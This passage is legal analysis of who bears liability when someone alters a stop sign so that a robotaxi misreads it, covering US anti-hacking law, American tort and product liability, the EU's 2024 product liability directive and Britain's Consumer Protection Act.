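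Calo and colleagues worry about what would follow if the prosecution won. In another of their hypotheticals, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes a shop's facial recognition system mistake her for someone else. If a defaced sign transmits information to a car, her face arguably transmits information to the camera. Limiting the Act to harmful conduct would not solve the problem, because an offence involving a government computer used for security requires no harm. Wearing such makeup to avoid recognition at an airport could then be a federal crime. The Act also punishes attempts, so someone who wore the makeup all day might be attempting to deceive every camera they passed.

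People have a right to paint their own faces but not to alter stop signs. That difference comes from outside the anti-hacking law, so it is a reason to prosecute the founder under laws about signs and dangerous conduct instead.

The Supreme Court has since narrowly interpreted a separate part of the Act, which prohibits obtaining information by exceeding authorised access to a computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a four-to-three split among the federal appeals courts over whether using a computer for an improper purpose counted as exceeding authorised access, and they predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading. It did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), by six votes to three. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access,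 because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons.

The decision does not settle the stop-sign case, because the founder obtains no information from the car. But the majority commented that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as the corruption of files. This makes it harder to argue that an altered sign damages a car's computer, and doubtful that an injured cyclist could recover medical costs through the Act's civil remedy.

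### Australian law

Section 477.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code may fit tampering better. It makes it an offence, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to impair electronic communication to or from a computer without authorisation. The person must know that the impairment is unauthorised, but need not access the computer. The Code defines electronic communication as the communication of information in any form by guided or unguided electromagnetic energy. Light is electromagnetic energy, so on a literal reading a stop sign communicates with a car's camera, and a sticker or a laser can impair that communication.

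A court might find this too literal, because the offence seems to be meant for computer networks. It would also raise the makeup problem again, although the Code partly resolves it. An impairment is unauthorised only if the person is not entitled to cause it, so a court could distinguish altering one's own face from altering a public road sign.

### New offences and their costs

Legislatures could instead create offences specifically for interfering with automated vehicles, as Britain has with section 22B and its extension of section 25. Several American measures from 2026 put duties on companies rather than outsiders. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 670* (2026), in a version proposed that February, would have required manufacturers to certify that they had taken reasonable action against cybersecurity threats, including "unauthorized access or interference". It set civil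 penalties of up to $1,000 a day for breaches but created no offence for people who interfere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill that would impose requirements on operators, such as rules on remote assistants and manual override systems, also with civil penalties. Other states may have gone further.

California has also adopted a rule that penalises robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A person who used a cone to immobilise a robotaxi in front of a fire engine could therefore get the company penalised, unless the rule excuses delays caused by outsiders.

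Legislatures can write offences that expressly cover machines, as California has done for licence plates. The California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* lists a $1,000 fine for manufacturing a product that obscures a plate or is intended to interfere with its "visual or electronic reading". Similar wording for traffic signs would remove any doubt about whether the law covers the sticker, but it would not cover the T-shirt. Extending it to anything that misleads a vehicle would be risky, because a mural or a costume can do that by accident.

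An offence that required intent to mislead a vehicle would protect an artist who had no idea how a machine would react, but it might still apply to protesters. In 2023, activists in San Francisco deliberately disabled robotaxis with cones to oppose their expansion. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that even deliberately obstructing a road can be lawful during a protest, depending on whether a conviction would be proportionate. An offence that punished any interference with a robotaxi, without a similar defence, could treat a brief protest more harshly because the vehicle had no driver. Requiring danger as well as intent would avoid most of this problem.

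Security researchers also intend to mislead the systems they test. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who used simple stickers to make a Tesla veer off course, and warn that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's severe penalties may discourage such work. The Act has no exemption for research into the resilience of AI systems, and Calo and colleagues recommend one. *Van Buren* reduced the risk somewhat by rejecting the theory that an improper purpose is enough to violate the Act. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, but that policy does not stop companies from suing.

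Researchers can buy a car and test it on a closed track, but they cannot buy most robotaxis, and a company may refuse to let outsiders test its fleet. An exemption should therefore cover tests the company has not approved, as long as they do not endanger the public. Altering a stop sign at an open junction should remain an offence even for researchers, because other road users have not agreed to take part.

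Broader offences would still not address how the vehicle is designed. Calo and colleagues point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act imposes no liability for making vulnerable hardware or software. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against companies whose products are too easy to trick, without treating the trick itself as hacking.

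## The view that the manufacturer should answer: American tort and product liability law

A cyclist who can collect only $20,000 from the teenager will next try to recover from the company that designed the robotaxi. The manufacturer is likely to know more than anyone else about what its system misreads, because it trains and tests the system and can study recordings from its vehicles. It can also make a whole fleet harder to mislead with a single software change, whereas a city has to inspect its signs one by one. And it can spread the cost of a judgment over the fleet's mileage. At the pace Stumpf reported for Waymo, about 4 million miles a week, a $1 million judgment comes to roughly half a cent for each mile driven in a year.

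Calo and colleagues also make the moral argument that failing to anticipate and address tricking is as irresponsible as inadequate security in general. Tricking a machine can achieve the same result as hacking it, so they worry that companies will invest too little in robustness if the law covers only hacking. The comparison is fair about the danger, since paint can injure the cyclist as badly as malicious code, but it is less helpful for deciding how much protection is enough. They leave open what "too easy" to trick would mean, although the standard they suggest for the Federal Trade Commission covers only known techniques. Even if the Commission adopted that standard, the cyclist could not sue under the Commission's statute and would still need a claim in tort.

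### The poisoned Tylenol capsules

The nearest precedents concern people who poisoned, stole or hijacked a product. The most favourable to manufacturers is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), from the federal trial court in Manhattan. In February 1986 Diane Elsroth died after taking two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules. Somebody had put cyanide in them, resealed the package so well that nobody noticed, and apparently returned it to a supermarket shelf. The murder was still unsolved when the court ruled. Elsroth's estate sued the supermarket and the manufacturer, McNeil, and lost every claim without a trial.

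McNeil knew about the danger from a series of similar murders around Chicago in 1982. The Food and Drug Administration had then required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter drugs. McNeil used three of the features the agency listed: a glued box, a shrink seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle. The court accepted that a skilled criminal could defeat all three. But the agency had concluded that "tamper-proof packaging is not possible", and the estate offered no evidence of a feasible package that would have worked better.

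The estate had a better argument about the capsules themselves, which are easier to poison than solid tablets, but the court rejected it as well. It held that drug manufacturers have no common-law duty to design their products to frustrate criminal tampering, and that selling capsules in sealed packaging was reasonable anyway. The estate also could not show that the killer would have left tablets alone. The court refused to spread the loss through the price of the drug, because that would make a stranger's crime one of McNeil's costs of doing business.

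A robotaxi manufacturer could use much of this reasoning. No vehicle can resist every attack, and a company that had built in several layers of protection would be in a similar position to McNeil. The main difference is that Elsroth's killer altered a safe product after it left the factory, while the teenager never touches the robotaxi, which arrives at the intersection in exactly the condition its manufacturer intended. The vehicle is meant to cope with real roads, where some signs are bent, faded or hidden by plants. *Elsroth* would also help a manufacturer much less if a teenager with a sticker could mislead its vehicles, because defeating the three seals without leaving a trace took an expert.

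### Duty and breach

To win a negligence claim, the cyclist must first show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care. People do not ordinarily have to protect others from crime. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, lists exceptions in a comment to section 302B. One applies when a person's own act has exposed someone else to a high degree of risk. The cyclist would argue that the manufacturer did this by putting on public roads a vehicle that anyone could mislead with a marker pen.

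*In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), from the same court as *Elsroth*, supports the cyclist. Victims of two of the hijacked flights sued Boeing over cockpit doors that intruders could force open. Boeing argued that it had no duty to prevent people from using its aircraft as weapons. Applying the law of Virginia and Pennsylvania, the court refused to dismiss the main claims. Earlier hijackings had made it foreseeable that intruders would try to enter a cockpit, although nobody had previously combined a hijacking with a suicide attack in this way. Boeing also argued that federal regulators had not required impenetrable doors, but the court did not think this settled what a careful manufacturer should have done. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the doors were unreasonably dangerous.

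New York law governed *Elsroth*, and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, recently came close to deciding a similar question. Several cities had sued Hyundai and Kia over a wave of thefts of cars that lacked standard anti-theft devices. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the New York court whether the companies owed the New York cities a duty of care in designing their cars. The New York court agreed that September to consider the question, but the case settled in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association that had urged the court not to base a duty on foreseeability alone. The law firm Dechert reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel let negligence claims go ahead under Ohio and Wisconsin law. An injured cyclist should find it easier to establish a duty than a city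 suing over the public cost of thefts, because careful vehicle design is mainly meant to prevent physical injury.

The next step is breach, which means the manufacturer took less care than it should have. Winkelman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that existing civil law was flexible enough to handle most claims over hacked vehicles, at least after small and medium-scale attacks. They expect breach to depend heavily on whether the weakness was already known to have been exploited, so they advised manufacturers to track attacks on autonomous vehicles and guard against similar ones.

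The trick in the hypothetical crash has been publicly known for years. By 2018, three of Calo's co-authors had shown that they could make an image classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A manufacturer could reply that fooling a classifier in an experiment is different from fooling a complete vehicle, a claim that would have to be judged on test results. That reply would be much weaker if somebody had already fooled one of the manufacturer's own vehicles on a road, and weaker still if this had happened repeatedly and the company had done nothing.

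If liability depends on whether a weakness has been exploited before, the first victim of a new trick may go uncompensated, and a manufacturer might prefer not to look for weaknesses. Courts reduce this problem by also considering what the company should have known. In Ohio, for instance, a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product, which includes testing it for possible hazards.

In Winkelman and colleagues' scenario, hackers take over a city's traffic lights. Holding the manufacturer liable is harder in this case, because a vehicle that enters an intersection on a green light is doing what a careful driver would do. An injured person would have to show that the vehicle should have noticed and avoided the cross traffic.

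In the same scenario, the cost may be too large to spread. Unlike a single altered stop sign, a weakness shared by a whole fleet could cause hundreds of crashes in one day. The researchers warn that a large-scale attack could bankrupt companies and cause losses greater than insurers can cover, and they suggest that policymakers consider a government backstop.

### Whether the tamperer's crime is a superseding cause

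If the cyclist proves that the manufacturer was careless, the manufacturer can still argue that the teenager's crime was a superseding cause that ended its responsibility. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second), a third party's intentional crime is ordinarily a superseding cause, even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it. The exception is where the defendant should have realised that it might be creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it.

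Under Section 449, if the chance of a third party's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. A manufacturer that is negligent because it ignored the risk of altered signs therefore cannot escape liability by pointing out that somebody altered a sign.

The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, relied on section 449 in *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc.* (2025). A 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia had killed Matthew Moshi, and a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai had severely injured Donald Strench. According to the complaints, a thief could take one of these cars in under 90 seconds by turning the ignition switch with something like a USB cord. An engine immobiliser, which prevents a car from starting without the right key, cost about $170. By 2015, 96% of other cars had one,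 compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais.

The trial court dismissed the claims under two Ohio decisions holding that an owner who leaves the keys in a car is not responsible for a thief's bad driving. The Sixth Circuit reversed the dismissal of the design-defect claims. It reasoned that Ohio courts judge foreseeability from the defendant's position, and a car manufacturer knows far more about theft than an ordinary owner. Federal regulators had adopted an anti-theft standard more than 50 years earlier, citing evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars became involved in accidents. A jury could therefore find that the companies should have expected thefts to lead to crashes, even if they could not have predicted exactly how. The court also cited Ohio cases in which an elevator manufacturer could be liable for injuries even though a vandal had tampered with the elevator. Those cases are closer to road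 tampering than the thefts are, and unlike *Elsroth*, they support holding the manufacturer liable.

One of the three judges, Eric Murphy, dissented on causation. Courthouse News reported that he had said at the oral argument, "A thief is a superseding cause that precludes liability." *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars*, a commentary by the law firm Stites & Harbison, notes that the majority relied firmly on Ohio law, so courts in other states could disagree. The wider litigation continues. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit revived insurers' claims against the South Korean parent companies in September 2026, but that ruling concerned jurisdiction in California.

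The cyclist's argument on causation is somewhat stronger than Moshi's. Two wrongful acts came between Kia's design and Moshi's death, because the teenager stole the car and then drove it badly. In the invented crash there is only one, and the manufacturer's own system does the driving. But Moshi's estate could point to a cheap device that nearly every competitor had installed, while the cyclist may struggle to find such a clear benchmark for reading altered signs.

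A manufacturer might prefer *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co. v. Patterson*, a 1963 Virginia case that Boeing relied on in the September 11 litigation. A six-year-old boy threw a railway switch while a long freight train stood across it. When the train moved, several cars derailed and damaged nearby property. The railroad won. It had used the same type of switch for more than 40 years, nobody had tampered with this one before, and preventing such an accident would have meant stationing employees at or near all its switches.

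The boy changed the route rather than the train, so this case is the closest factual match to an altered sign. But its reasoning depends on conditions that robotaxi companies do not meet. People have been altering stop signs for decades, as *Hallett* shows, and a manufacturer can protect its vehicles through software without guarding every sign. The decision would help a manufacturer more if the tamperer did something nobody had thought of. Courts have similarly refused to hold fertiliser manufacturers liable for bombings in New York and Oklahoma City, because the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that terrorists would turn their products into bombs.

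### Design defect

Product liability gives the cyclist a second claim, one that in most states does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. Virginia is an exception, as the September 11 court noted, because it does not allow strict liability in product cases. Strict liability may also be harder to apply to a robotaxi company that designs and runs its own vehicles, since it may never have sold one. Courts have applied strict liability to businesses that lease their products, but a taxi ride looks more like a service. Negligence may be the safer claim against such a company.

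The older test for a design defect is the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test helps the cyclist when the tampering deceives only machines, because most people would expect a robotaxi to stop at a sign they can read themselves. They may expect less if somebody has bent the sign to the ground.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), however, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A manufacturer would argue that jurors have no such experience of how image-recognition software handles stickers. The cyclist's lawyer would describe the same event as a car running a stop sign, which every juror understands.

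The alternative is the risk-utility test, in which the court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The September 11 court listed eleven factors for applying it under Pennsylvania law, including how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, how that design would harm the product, and whether the manufacturer can spread the loss through prices or insurance. The *Elsroth* court did not give loss spreading this role.

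Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. New York has a similar requirement, which defeated the claim about Tylenol's packaging. In California, by contrast, a plaintiff has had to show only that the design caused the injury since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would help a cyclist who cannot inspect the software.

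In the invented crash, the most obvious alternative design would have the vehicle slow down whenever its map and cameras disagreed about a stop sign. A simpler design would check the sign's shape, because American stop signs have eight sides and speed limit signs are rectangular. Neither would require new hardware on a vehicle that already has cameras and a detailed map.

Adding lidar or radar might help against a fake pedestrian on a screen, but it is a less convincing alternative design when someone has altered a printed sign. The cyclist has to choose an alternative that would have prevented this particular crash, and a generally safer design may not qualify.

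A third possibility is for the vehicle to be more cautious at intersections, whatever the signs appear to show. In the invented crash, the robotaxi misread the sign and then hit a cyclist whom its sensors might have detected. The sticker explains only the misreading. If the vehicle had time to see the cyclist and brake, the manufacturer may be liable for the vehicle's failure to do so, and the dispute about the sign becomes less important. Marchant and Bazzi argue more generally in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that because autonomous vehicles can avoid collisions that a person could not, a lawyer can claim after almost any crash that the vehicle should have avoided it.

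Every alternative has a cost, which a court would try to weigh against the losses it would prevent. As an invented example, suppose a fleet of 5,000 robotaxis would have one crash like the cyclist's every two years, each causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, or $100 per vehicle. A check that prevented half of these crashes would be worth up to $50 per vehicle a year.

Writing the software might well cost less than that across a large fleet. False alarms are the more serious drawback. Cities replace stop signs with other signs, and a vehicle that slowed sharply whenever its map was out of date could cause rear-end collisions. The manufacturer's best evidence would therefore be tests showing that a map check caused more crashes than it prevented, and a company that never ran such tests would have trouble making that argument.

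The manufacturer can be liable even though no system resists every attack, because neither negligence nor the risk-utility test requires a vehicle that nobody can fool. The cyclist needs to identify one reasonable improvement that would have prevented the crash, and the claim should fail if there was none.

### Warnings and updates after sale

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. This is the weakest of the cyclist's claims, because a warning in a manual or on a passenger's screen would not have reached the cyclist. *Elsroth* also weakens this claim, because the court held that manufacturers have no duty to warn that criminals might misuse their products.

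A warning could still be useful if a separate operator runs the manufacturer's vehicles. An operator that knew about a weakness in reading stop signs could reroute its vehicles or suspend the service until the manufacturer fixed it. If one company both makes and operates the vehicles, the real complaint is that it kept them on the road despite knowing about the weakness.

Many weaknesses come to light only after vehicles are on the road. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) recognises a duty to warn after sale when a reasonable seller would. This depends partly on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning. Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government required the recall, or if the seller chose to carry one out and did it carelessly.

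It is unclear how these rules apply to software updates. Recalls are expensive because manufacturers must trace products and persuade owners to bring them in. Over-the-air updates avoid most of that expense, which weakens the main reason for limiting the duty to recall. A court could still follow section 11 and leave the matter to regulators. The uncertainty matters less for a robotaxi company that controls its own fleet, because each time it sends out a vehicle with a known weakness, it makes a new decision that a jury can judge under ordinary negligence.

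The Kia and Hyundai cases show that manufacturers can agree to provide a remedy after sale without a court first ruling that they must. In a settlement announced by the Minnesota Attorney General (2025), the companies agreed to offer owners free zinc-reinforced ignition cylinder protectors, including for cars that had previously qualified only for a software update, and to fit immobilisers to all future vehicles sold in the United States.

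Updates can shift some responsibility from the manufacturer to the vehicle's owner or operator. Winkelman and colleagues point out that an owner who rejects an important security update may be liable if a hacker then exploits the weakness it would have fixed. The same reasoning would apply to an operator that put off an update designed to detect altered signs.

### The comparison with a human driver

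Manufacturers will often argue that a person would have made the same mistake. Marchant and Bazzi discuss this argument in relation to Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road at night. They think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the vehicle's lidar reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the person supervising the vehicle was watching a television show on her phone. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives.

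If Uber should pay even though a human driver would have hit Herzberg, automated vehicles have to meet a higher standard than people do. Marchant and Bazzi worry that this could delay vehicles that are safer overall. They expect crashes to fall but manufacturers' share of liability to rise, and possibly the total amount manufacturers pay as well. For example, manufacturers might pay for two of every 100 crashes that human drivers cause. If robotaxis replaced those drivers and caused only 20 crashes, but manufacturers paid for all 20, crashes would fall by 80% and manufacturers would pay for ten times as many.

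That is a real concern about the total burden on manufacturers, but a weaker reason to excuse a particular defect. Under the risk-utility test, courts compare a design with other feasible designs, and a vehicle that is safer than a human driver in most respects may still lack a cheap protection against altered signs. Society would also save what it now spends on the other 80 crashes, so robotaxi companies could in principle charge enough to cover the extra liability and still offer a better bargain.

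In tampering cases, comparing the vehicle with a human driver can also work against the manufacturer. The manufacturer can fairly argue that a missing or flattened stop sign may deceive a person as easily as a machine. But a small sticker deceives only the machine, and if every human driver would have stopped, a jury will want to know why the company put a vehicle on the road that could not.

### Judging in hindsight

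After a crash, almost any trick can seem predictable, and Marchant and Bazzi list this hindsight bias among the factors that make jurors less sympathetic to manufacturers. Another is a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis. The risk-utility test depends on weighing costs against benefits, but a company that does so carefully in advance may look callous to a jury. Marchant and Bazzi list compliance with standards as a factor that makes jurors more sympathetic.

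Several rules limit the effect of hindsight. Judges can end weak cases before trial, as in *Elsroth*, where the court resolved the disputed facts in the estate's favour and still ruled for McNeil. Plaintiffs in many states need evidence of a feasible alternative design, which usually means finding an expert. Courts also generally judge a design by what the manufacturer should have known when it made the product. In *Moshi*, the Sixth Circuit gave no weight to the "Kia Challenge", a social media trend that encouraged teenagers to steal the cars, because the trend began years after the companies built them.

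This last protection may be weaker for vehicles whose software changes every few weeks. A lawyer could argue that each release is a new design, so the manufacturer must account for every attack reported before the latest release. That argument seems reasonable if the company could have included a fix in the release, although engineers need time to develop and test one.

Manufacturers still face pressure to settle under all of these rules. In December 2017 a motorcyclist crashed into a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco, and the police report put the blame entirely on him. He sued General Motors anyway, and the company settled on undisclosed terms his lawyer described as satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi wonder whether the company feared bad publicity or a jury's reaction to an unfamiliar technology. A manufacturer facing the injured cyclist might also settle. The cyclist would then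 receive some money, but no court would decide whether the vehicle should have recognised the altered sign.

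## European product liability when a third party contributes to the harm

In the United States, a manufacturer can argue that the teenager's crime was a superseding cause, and the outcome may vary from state to state. The European Union has a common rule. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to the victim even if somebody else contributed to the harm. Member states must write the directive into their own legislation by 9 December 2026. The cyclist would still have to show that the robotaxi was defective, which is likely to be the main dispute when somebody has altered a sign.

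### Software, maps and updates

The directive imposes strict liability, as did the 1985 directive it replaces. The earlier law did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. Article 4 of the new directive expressly includes it, so a company that develops an automated driving system is a manufacturer even if another company builds the car.

The directive can also cover a robotaxi company that has never sold one of its vehicles, because its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The directive applies once that company first uses the product commercially in the EU. In America, the lack of a sale might be a problem for the cyclist.

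The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats some digital services as parts of the product. Its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the articles, give the example of live traffic data supplied to a navigation system. A map feed would probably count too, so a map that wrongly left out a stop sign could make a robotaxi defective. Internet access does not count, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can still be defective. A court could apply similar reasoning to a robotaxi that becomes unsafe when somebody fakes a satellite signal.

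Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply them, but a manufacturer may be liable if it could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not. An exception applies if the owner failed to install an update, but it does not help a robotaxi company that owns its fleet.

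### The safety that people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The test is objective, so it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what this cyclist expected. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale.

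The relevant use of a robotaxi is driving through a city, where some signs are damaged. A manufacturer might argue that altering a stop sign is a crime and not a foreseeable use of the vehicle, which is true but does not change the use being assessed. The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as the behaviour of children or of a machine operator who loses concentration. Those examples concern people using the product, so they apply only loosely to a teenager who alters a sign and never touches the vehicle.

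Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A rule requiring the vehicle to withstand manipulated images would greatly help the cyclist's claim, because a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm creates a presumption that the product is defective. A rule about keeping intruders out of the vehicle's software would help little, since the teenager did not break in.

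If the manufacturer improves its sign recognition after the crash, the update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is sensible because a company might otherwise hesitate to fix a weakness while a claim was pending.

### The third-party rule

Under Article 13, a third party's "act or omission" does not reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. Article 8 of the 1985 directive contained a similar rule. Recital 55 adds the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

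The article covers any act by a third party, so it applies to altering a sign even though that is not the same as exploiting a vulnerability in a computer system. It also covers omissions, so the road authority's failure to repair the sign for two days would not reduce the cyclist's claim either. If the robotaxi was defective, the manufacturer would owe the cyclist the whole $1,000,000. It could then seek contributions under national law, but the teenager has only $20,000, so the manufacturer would bear at least $980,000 unless the road authority or somebody else was also liable. A court could reduce the award if the cyclist's own carelessness had contributed to the crash.

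The manufacturer might still argue that the teenager was the only real cause. Recital 55 makes that argument difficult, because in its example the manufacturer remains liable when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, and people who do that are often criminals too. Section 449 of the American Restatement leads to a similar result when the defendant was negligent.

### Whether misreading an altered sign is a defect

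The third-party rule applies only if the product is defective. Recital 55 has the same limit, since it refers to a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A successful attack therefore does not by itself prove a defect.

The cyclist would argue that people expect a self-driving vehicle to stop at a stop sign, and that a vehicle that can recognise only clean signs is not safe enough because vandalised and faded ones are common. A warning would not excuse the manufacturer, and the directive does not require the cyclist to propose a safer design, although many American states would.

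The recitals would also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This follows a 2015 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. If courts extend the idea to software, proof that one robotaxi was defective could establish a defect in every vehicle running the same version.

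The manufacturer would reply that the public is entitled to expect reasonable safety, not a vehicle that can withstand any sabotage. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission accepted a similar limit when they considered which vehicles Britain should authorise. They thought a self-driving system need not deal with "absolutely everything", and gave a meteor strike and a plane landing on a motorway as events too unlikely to consider. But they also expected early systems to meet fairly common events they could not handle, such as floods. The vehicle should then recognise the problem and either stop safely or ask a person to take over. Altered signs are much more like floods than meteor strikes, so this approach tends to favour the cyclist, at least if the robotaxi's map conflicted with what its cameras detected.

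National courts may also consider what was technically possible. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a driver who had swerved onto the unpaved edge of a road to avoid an oncoming car. His side airbags went off without a collision, and he claimed that this had caused a stroke. The court held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science makes possible and that are reasonable given the danger. It sent the case back for further findings, including on whether a safer design had been available. Under this approach, a German court might ask much the same questions about a robotaxi's sign recognition as an American court applying the risk-utility test.

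As under the American consumer-expectation test, the cyclist has the better argument if people could still read the altered sign. If they could not, the claim would depend more on the vehicle's map and on whether the vehicle could have braked in time.

### The state-of-knowledge defence

Under what is often called the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company itself knew. In a 1997 case, an adviser to the Court of Justice suggested that research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal might not be accessible to a European manufacturer. This exception for inaccessible research will rarely help robotaxi companies, because much of the research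 on how to mislead image recognition is in English and free online.

The defence would almost certainly fail in the invented crash, since the trick has been publicly known for years. It would have a better chance if nobody had tried the trick before, but the cyclist could answer that the defect is a general weakness against manipulated images, which engineers have known about for years. Courts have yet to decide how broadly to define the defect in such a case, and the definition may determine who wins. The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, so it does not protect a company that knew about a weakness but had no fix.

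Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on the knowledge that existed when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new defence refers to that time "or" to the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, though a company might rely on the "or" to argue that knowledge at launch is enough. If the recital is followed, a robotaxi company has to keep up with published attacks for as long as it can update its vehicles.

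Member states can exclude the defence in two ways. They can keep an existing exclusion if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 directive. They can also introduce a new exclusion for specific categories of product if it is proportionate and serves a public interest. A government could propose one for automated vehicles, so that the first victim of a previously unknown form of tampering would not bear the loss.

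### Dates and national law

The new regime covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The cutoff was originally 9 December (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Because the old directive covered only products marketed before 9 December, neither law would have applied to a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

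Older vehicles stay under the old rules even if they crash years later. A major software change may bring an older vehicle under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one. An update that turned a car with driver assistance into a self-driving car might qualify if it increased the risk and the manufacturer's original risk assessment had not foreseen it.

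Germany is replacing its Product Liability Act of 1989. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, first debated the bill on 4 March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026). The governing coalition announced in October that the Bundestag had passed it (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new law covers software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The 1989 Act capped a manufacturer's total liability at €85 million for injuries from identical products with the same defect. The EU directive prohibits such caps, which could matter greatly if one weakness caused crashes across a fleet.

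The French Civil Code has long contained the third-party rule, so a French cyclist could also rely on it under the old regime. On other points, a cyclist in a country that misses the directive's deadline could not enforce the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as possible.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

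The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's proven carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

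The withdrawal does little to weaken the cyclist's claim against the manufacturer, since the product liability directive has its own rules on evidence and presumptions. It matters more in a claim against a separate operator, such as one that kept its robotaxis running after a warning about altered signs. Such an operator is not a manufacturer, so the cyclist might have to prove fault and causation under national law. Claims against the teenager and the road authority also depend on national law, which Article 2 of the directive leaves intact.

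### Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987

Britain no longer has to follow new EU directives. Its strict liability regime is still the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive, and the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 did not reform it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Northern Ireland is an exception because of its post-Brexit arrangements, and it is due to adopt the new directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform* (2025).

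The 1987 Act makes a producer liable for damage caused "wholly or partly" by a defect, so the teenager's involvement would not defeat the claim. The Act applies only to goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as goods. This matters less for the cyclist, because a robotaxi is plainly goods and its software is part of it. The bigger difficulty is that a producer has a defence if it never supplied the product "to another". A company that builds robotaxis and keeps them for its own taxi service could try to use that defence.

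English judges have also disagreed about what the public is entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. The High Court held that the blood was defective whether or not the authority could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that broke, another High Court judge thought that courts could consider whether a risk was avoidable and what it would cost to remove. The first approach would help the cyclist, while a manufacturer with no practical way to detect altered signs would rely on the second.

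The British state-of-knowledge defence is more generous to manufacturers, at least in its wording. It depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission challenged this as too lenient, but the Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 1997 because it had no evidence that British courts would misapply the directive. The relevant time is generally when the producer supplied the product, so a British manufacturer has a stronger argument than an EU one that it can ignore attacks discovered later.

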